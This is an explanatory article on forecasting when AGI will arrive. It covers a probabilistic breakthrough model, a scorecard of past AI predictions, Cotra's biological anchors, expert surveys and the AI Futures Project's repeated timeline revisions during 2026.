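Suppose that breakthroughs arrive at random, one every five years on average, and that AGI needs *n* of them in sequence. The chance of still waiting after *t* years is

P(T > t) = e^(−t/5) × [1 + t/5 + (t/5)²/2! + … + (t/5)^(n−1)/(n−1)!]

For one breakthrough, only the first term in the brackets remains, which gives the same formula as for radioactive decay.

| Breakthroughs needed | Median wait | 80% range |
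|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 years | 0.5 to 11.5 years |
| 2 | 8.4 years | 2.7 to 19.4 years |
| 3 | 13.4 years | 5.5 to 26.6 years |

Even with a known rate and only one breakthrough to wait for, the upper end of the range is more than 20 times the lower end. In this model, time already spent waiting also doesn't shorten the remaining wait. If five years pass without the breakthrough, the median remaining wait is still 3.5 years. A forecaster who says "three or four years away" every year for a decade may therefore have been unlucky rather than mistaken, although the same record also fits someone who was wrong about the rate.

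Disagreements between forecasters depend most on how many breakthroughs they think AGI still needs. Two forecasters who share every other assumption will give median dates ten years apart if one thinks it needs one breakthrough and the other thinks it needs three. Better data on past breakthroughs would not settle how many are needed, because that depends on what present systems lack.

Within one person's forecast, luck in when breakthroughs arrive can matter more than uncertainty about how many are needed. If someone thinks the number is equally likely to be one, two or three, luck accounts for three quarters of the variance, but this falls to one third if they think every number from zero to ten is equally likely. Uncertainty about the number accounts for the rest. The wider range is closer to the real dispute because it includes zero, and some researchers think present methods are already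 enough.

The model's main weakness is that it assumes a fixed rate of breakthroughs. If AI speeds up research so that the rate doubles every two years, the median wait for three breakthroughs falls from 13.4 years to 5.0, and the 80% range narrows to between 3.1 and 6.7 years. But nobody knows how fast the rate is rising, and the narrower range assumes that the forecaster does.

Breakthroughs also needn't come in sequence. If three teams work on three separate problems at once, each with an average wait of five years, the median time until all three succeed is 7.9 years.

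The five-year average is an assumption. If the breakthroughs are AlexNet in 2012, the transformer in 2017 and reasoning models in 2024, the average gap is six years. Adding RLHF and chain of thought, which both became prominent in 2022, reduces it to three. Researchers often can't tell at the time which advances are breakthroughs. For example, "Attention Is All You Need" presented the transformer mainly as a better way to translate between languages.

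### Forecasts that events have tested

Past forecasts can show whether forecasters tend to expect AI progress too early or too late. Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters in 2021 to predict scores on four benchmarks, including MATH, a set of competition maths problems. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a tournament in 2022 for AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events). Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) also reports a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers.

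In the table, "too early" means that the forecaster expected progress sooner than it came, and "too late" means the opposite.

| Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1958: a computer will be world chess champion within ten years | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 | about 30 years too early |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016: AI will do better than radiologists within five years | hospitals were still short of radiologists in 2025 | too early |
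| Steinhardt's forecasters, 2021: 12.7% on MATH by June 2022 | 50.3% | too late |
| Steinhardt's forecasters, 2021: 70.4% on recognising deliberately distorted images by June 2022 | 66.6% | slightly too early |
| FRI tournament, 2022: chance of AI gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 is 2.3% (superforecasters) or 8.6% (experts) | two companies' models reached gold standard in July 2025 | too late |
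| AI researchers, December 2024: AI will solve a famous open mathematics problem in about 2054 | Riemann Hypothesis, November 2026 | about 28 years too late |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025: AI will write 90% of code within six months | over 80% of Anthropic's merged code in May 2026 | at least 8 months too early |
| Todd, August 2025: 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 | too late |
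| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic will earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion a year by July 2026 | too late |

The forecasts that were too late were mostly about benchmarks and mathematics, while those that were too early were often about AI taking over a kind of work. Hinton may have been right that a program could match radiologists on many sets of test images, but the job includes much more than reading one image at a time. OpenAI's internal data also showed this gap between benchmark scores and real work. Revenue is an exception, since people paid for AI sooner than expected. Todd points out that most forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on employment or GDP by now.

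The forecast for the MATH benchmark seemed bold but was too cautious. The best score in 2021 was about 7%, and Steinhardt was surprised that his forecasters expected more than 50% by 2025. Google's Minerva reached that level three years early.

Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, a researcher who expected smoother progress, had a well-known disagreement about the olympiad forecast. In early 2022 Christiano gave AI less than an 8% chance of gold by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. Yudkowsky was closer, but one result can't show that 16% was too low. Progress was also fairly smooth, as Christiano expected in general, since Google DeepMind's system had missed gold by one point in 2024.

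A mathematician guided Claude to the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, so a strict reader might not count the 2054 forecast as met until AI solves such a problem alone. Even so, few of the researchers can have expected anything like the results of 2026. Todd had given such a success only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He thought there might be a large gap between problems with known answers and those that need new ideas.

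He identifies two other mistakes. He often chose a figure halfway between the fast and slow trends, because in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as small, but if success rates follow an S-shaped curve, it represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes another, more specific forecasting error. Its author had correctly expected the 50% time horizon to be longer on easily checked software tasks than on METR's tasks, but he predicted it would be about four times as long, and it turned out to be about 20 times as long.

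Todd concludes that company leaders have forecast better than their reputation suggests. What they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18. However, 18 months of unusually fast progress favours anyone who predicts speed, and someone equally optimistic in 1958 would have been wrong for decades. In its most ambitious forecast, Anthropic told the American government in March 2025 that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. That deadline is now close. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives reasons for scepticism. Claude's mathematics now fits part of Anthropic's forecast, but nobody has shown the same in biology or most other fields.

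### A forecast revised in months

*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a LessWrong post from June 2024, is unusual because it attached probabilities to the dispute about reasoning. It gave a 10% chance that language models on their own would reach 85% on the ARC puzzles before systems that combined them with other methods. It gave a 60% chance that the next generation of models would reach that score with Python and a simple loop, and a 65% chance that current architectures, with tools, would eventually do original AI research.

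Then o1-preview appeared and did much better on disguised Blocksworld problems. In a follow-up that November, the author raised the three figures to 20%, 75% and 80%. About six weeks later, o3 passed the 85% mark. This may not count as the event given a 20% chance, since o3 had trained on public ARC puzzles and that run cost more than the leaderboard allowed. Even so, the revision was in the right direction and probably too small.

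The forecast about original research is still hard to score. The author admitted that it had no precise test and that he would neither buy nor sell a bet at 65%. A supporter could cite the mathematics of 2026, while a critic could cite the two rejected AI studies from July. AGI forecasts often have this problem, and the events people care about most usually have the vaguest tests.

### Forecasts that nobody can score yet

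Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy was for years the most influential forecast based on computing power. It gave a 10% chance of "transformative AI" by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Transformative meant as important as the Industrial Revolution. The blogger Scott Alexander sets out her method in *Biological Anchors*:

1. Estimate how much computation the human brain does. The central figure was about 10^15 operations a second.
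2. Allow for AI being less efficient than evolution's design, which raises this to 10^16.
3. Estimate the computation needed to train a network of that size. Depending on how long the system has to wait to learn whether it did well, this came to 10^30, 10^33 or 10^36 operations.
4. Find the year in which better algorithms, cheaper chips and larger budgets would make such a training run affordable.

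Another of Cotra's approaches treated a human childhood as a training run, which gave only 10^24 operations. If affordable training, including gains from better algorithms, grew tenfold every three years, going from 10^24 to 10^36 operations would take 36 years. Language models soon passed 10^24 operations without reaching human level, so childhood was a poor guide to how much training developers' actual methods needed.

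Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach because brains and computers may use computation so differently that we can learn little about one from the other. He noted that Hans Moravec had used a similar comparison in 1988 to predict human-level AI by about 2010. Yudkowsky expected AGI earlier than Cotra did but offered few numbers, which makes his forecast harder to test than hers.

Cotra moved her median to about 2040 in 2022, and after METR's report she warned that superintelligence could be a year away. Those changes suggest that she now considers her original forecast of 2052 too late, but it could still prove right.

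Surveys of experts have a different weakness in that the answers can depend on how the question is worded. AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The estimated date for a 50% chance was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023, when 2,778 researchers responded. When AI Impacts asked some of the 2023 respondents about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast and formed one in response to the question.

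In spring 2026, FRI's panel of experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, and its superforecasters gave 2047. Both figures assume AGI arrives before 2100, to which the panel gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the median would be later, roughly the year when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%. The panel used a demanding definition, under which AI had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is not mainly physical.

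### How the AI Futures Project changed its dates

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has revised its forecasts more often and more openly than almost anyone else. News reports sometimes confuse its milestones:

- **Superhuman coder** was the coding milestone in *AI 2027*, which the group published in April 2025.
- **Automated Coder** replaced it and is slightly easier to reach. It is the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
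- **Superhuman AI researcher** is the same idea for all of AI research. The company would rather rely entirely on AI than on the best human researchers without it.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI** is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is what the group usually means by AGI.

The scenario put these events in 2027, although its authors' medians were later. In December 2025 the group released a new model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model did, largely because it forecast a smaller speedup of research from AI before that point. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026) reported the new model's typical dates as May 2031 for an Automated Coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, said progress seemed somewhat slower than in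 the scenario and gave his own date as "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*.

During 2026 the dates moved the other way. The medians below belong to Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland.

| Milestone | Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | around the end of 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| Automated Coder | April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
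| Automated Coder | August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | before METR's November report | about the end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 |

Some of the changes came from data and some from judgement. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says that Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their estimates of how long METR's time horizon takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% horizon that he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. No measurement required this second change, which he made because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. It removes 1.6 doublings, which at four months each account for about six months of his 18-month shift.

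By August the group had stopped relying on time horizons alone, since nobody knew which horizon would be enough. It added two other methods, one that extends AI companies' revenue and one that extends the speed-up programmers get from AI. For the second, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe a simple version. If programmers now work *u* times as fast, the quantity u − 1 doubles every *d* months and an Automated Coder needs a speed-up of *U*, then the wait is

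d × log₂[(U − 1)/(u − 1)]

With Kokotajlo's values of u = 2, d = 5 and U = 20, the wait is 21 months, which gives May 2028. The least certain input is u, the present speed-up. METR had measured a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times but thought this was too low, while Anthropic's staff estimated 4 times. With the other values unchanged, a speed-up of 1.2 gives May 2029 and a speed-up of 4 gives September 2027.

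All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which he took as a reason for more confidence. But the same person chose the inputs to all three, and AI Futures Project acknowledges that the authors may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also got very different ranges from the same model. Kokotajlo's 80% range for an Automated Coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, while Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Lifland allowed more for mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. He had done so once before, forecasting a superhuman coder in 2030 when the earlier model's estimate was December 2028, and in August he thought his caution had proved right.

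Five days after METR reported the doubling at Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote that they all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They gave a 35% to 65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows progress by a substantial amount.

### Responsive or fragile?

The group's November forecast came from several methods. One extends the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line and gives July or September 2027. Another extends the speed-up that staff have reported and gives mid-2028. The most elaborate method runs the group's full model many times and keeps only the runs in which AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026, a figure based on the group's reading of METR's finding. In those runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027.

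Even in Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the fastest of the group's, that much acceleration had a less than 4% chance. Fewer than 400 of 10,000 runs would therefore pass the filter, and those would have extreme settings. If the model was wrong in some other way, the remaining runs could be a poor guide to what happens next. Lifland and colleagues say they tried to find out why the model had failed but reached no strong conclusions.

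That 4% amounts to odds of 1 to 24 before METR's report, and Bayes' rule shows how far the report should raise them. Suppose that METR was six times as likely to report a doubling if AI had really sped up progress by 1.7 times as if the true effect were much smaller. The odds would then rise to 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. To pass 50%, the report would have to be more than 24 times as likely in the first case, and METR's estimate was too uncertain for so high a ratio to seem likely. The group's shift makes more sense if its authors already doubted the 4%, or if other evidence pointed the same way. They say that the report was the largest of several influences.

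A large change in a median can also come from a moderate change in belief. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that AGI needs no new breakthrough and arrives within two years, and a 70% chance that it needs three breakthroughs, which come at an average rate of one every five years. The median is about nine years away. If new evidence raises the 30% to 55%, the median falls below two years. Someone who reads only the medians would see a drop of about seven years, but not that it came from raising one probability by 25 points.

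Good forecasters shouldn't change their minds in a predictable direction, because anyone who expects to adopt an earlier date next month should adopt it now. In 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its forecast later, and in 2026 it moved it earlier three times, so its record shows no fixed bias overall. But three moves in the same direction suggest that the April and August updates were too small. Mowshowitz makes a similar criticism of everyone who changed their views sharply after METR's report, because the AI companies had already been describing the acceleration. He notes that METR's own team hadn't expected it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

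The clearest sign of fragility is the change in the group's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August the estimate had risen to 70% to 90%, but the research speed-up was still far behind the other measures. In November the group put the speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. AI can't have changed that much in three months, so most of the difference must come from how poorly anyone could measure the speed-up before METR gained access to Anthropic's data.

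The group published its assumptions, compared them with events and revised its forecast when an important one failed. The revisions also show that the date depends heavily on one quantity that outsiders still can't check. Lifland's August range, from 2027 to 2070, conveyed that uncertainty better than any of the medians.

### Those who expect a longer wait

METR's report was the nearest thing yet to Yudkowsky's fire alarm, and experts disagreed about it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Christiano, now on OpenAI's board, as seeing a reasonable chance that a disaster kills very large numbers of people within six months, or that someone overthrows the government. It also quotes a sceptic who thought the report "is missing too much" because of Anthropic's redactions. Even most people who worry about such disasters thought they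 were more likely a few years away than a few months.

Naam argues that the gap between the forecasts and the work AI does inside companies grew between June and October. Redwood Research's forecaster thinks the gap is smaller and sees no sign that it is growing rapidly. He estimates that time horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are a half or a third of those on METR's tasks. Naam's much larger gap is for a success rate of 80%, while METR's main measure uses 50%, so both could be partly right. If companies mostly need reliable work, Naam's figure is the better guide to when AI could replace their researchers.

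The widest disagreement is with FRI's panel. The AI Futures Project gives a 35% to 65% chance that an AI will match the best experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. The panel's median date for an AI that outperforms most professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical is more than 20 years later. Different definitions can't explain the gap, because an AI that met the first definition would also meet the second. The panel answered before the autumn's mathematical results and METR's report, and its experts may have changed their forecasts since. Their forecasts also included any real-world delays, while the AI Futures Project assumes that nobody slows AI development substantially.

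That assumption may make the shorter forecast impossible to test. If development continues at full speed and no superhuman AI researcher exists by the end of 2027, the group was wrong. But OpenAI and Anthropic have already paused some training or delayed the use of new models, and both have called for the industry to slow down. If they slow down substantially, the lack of such a researcher by then could leave it unclear whether the forecast was right.
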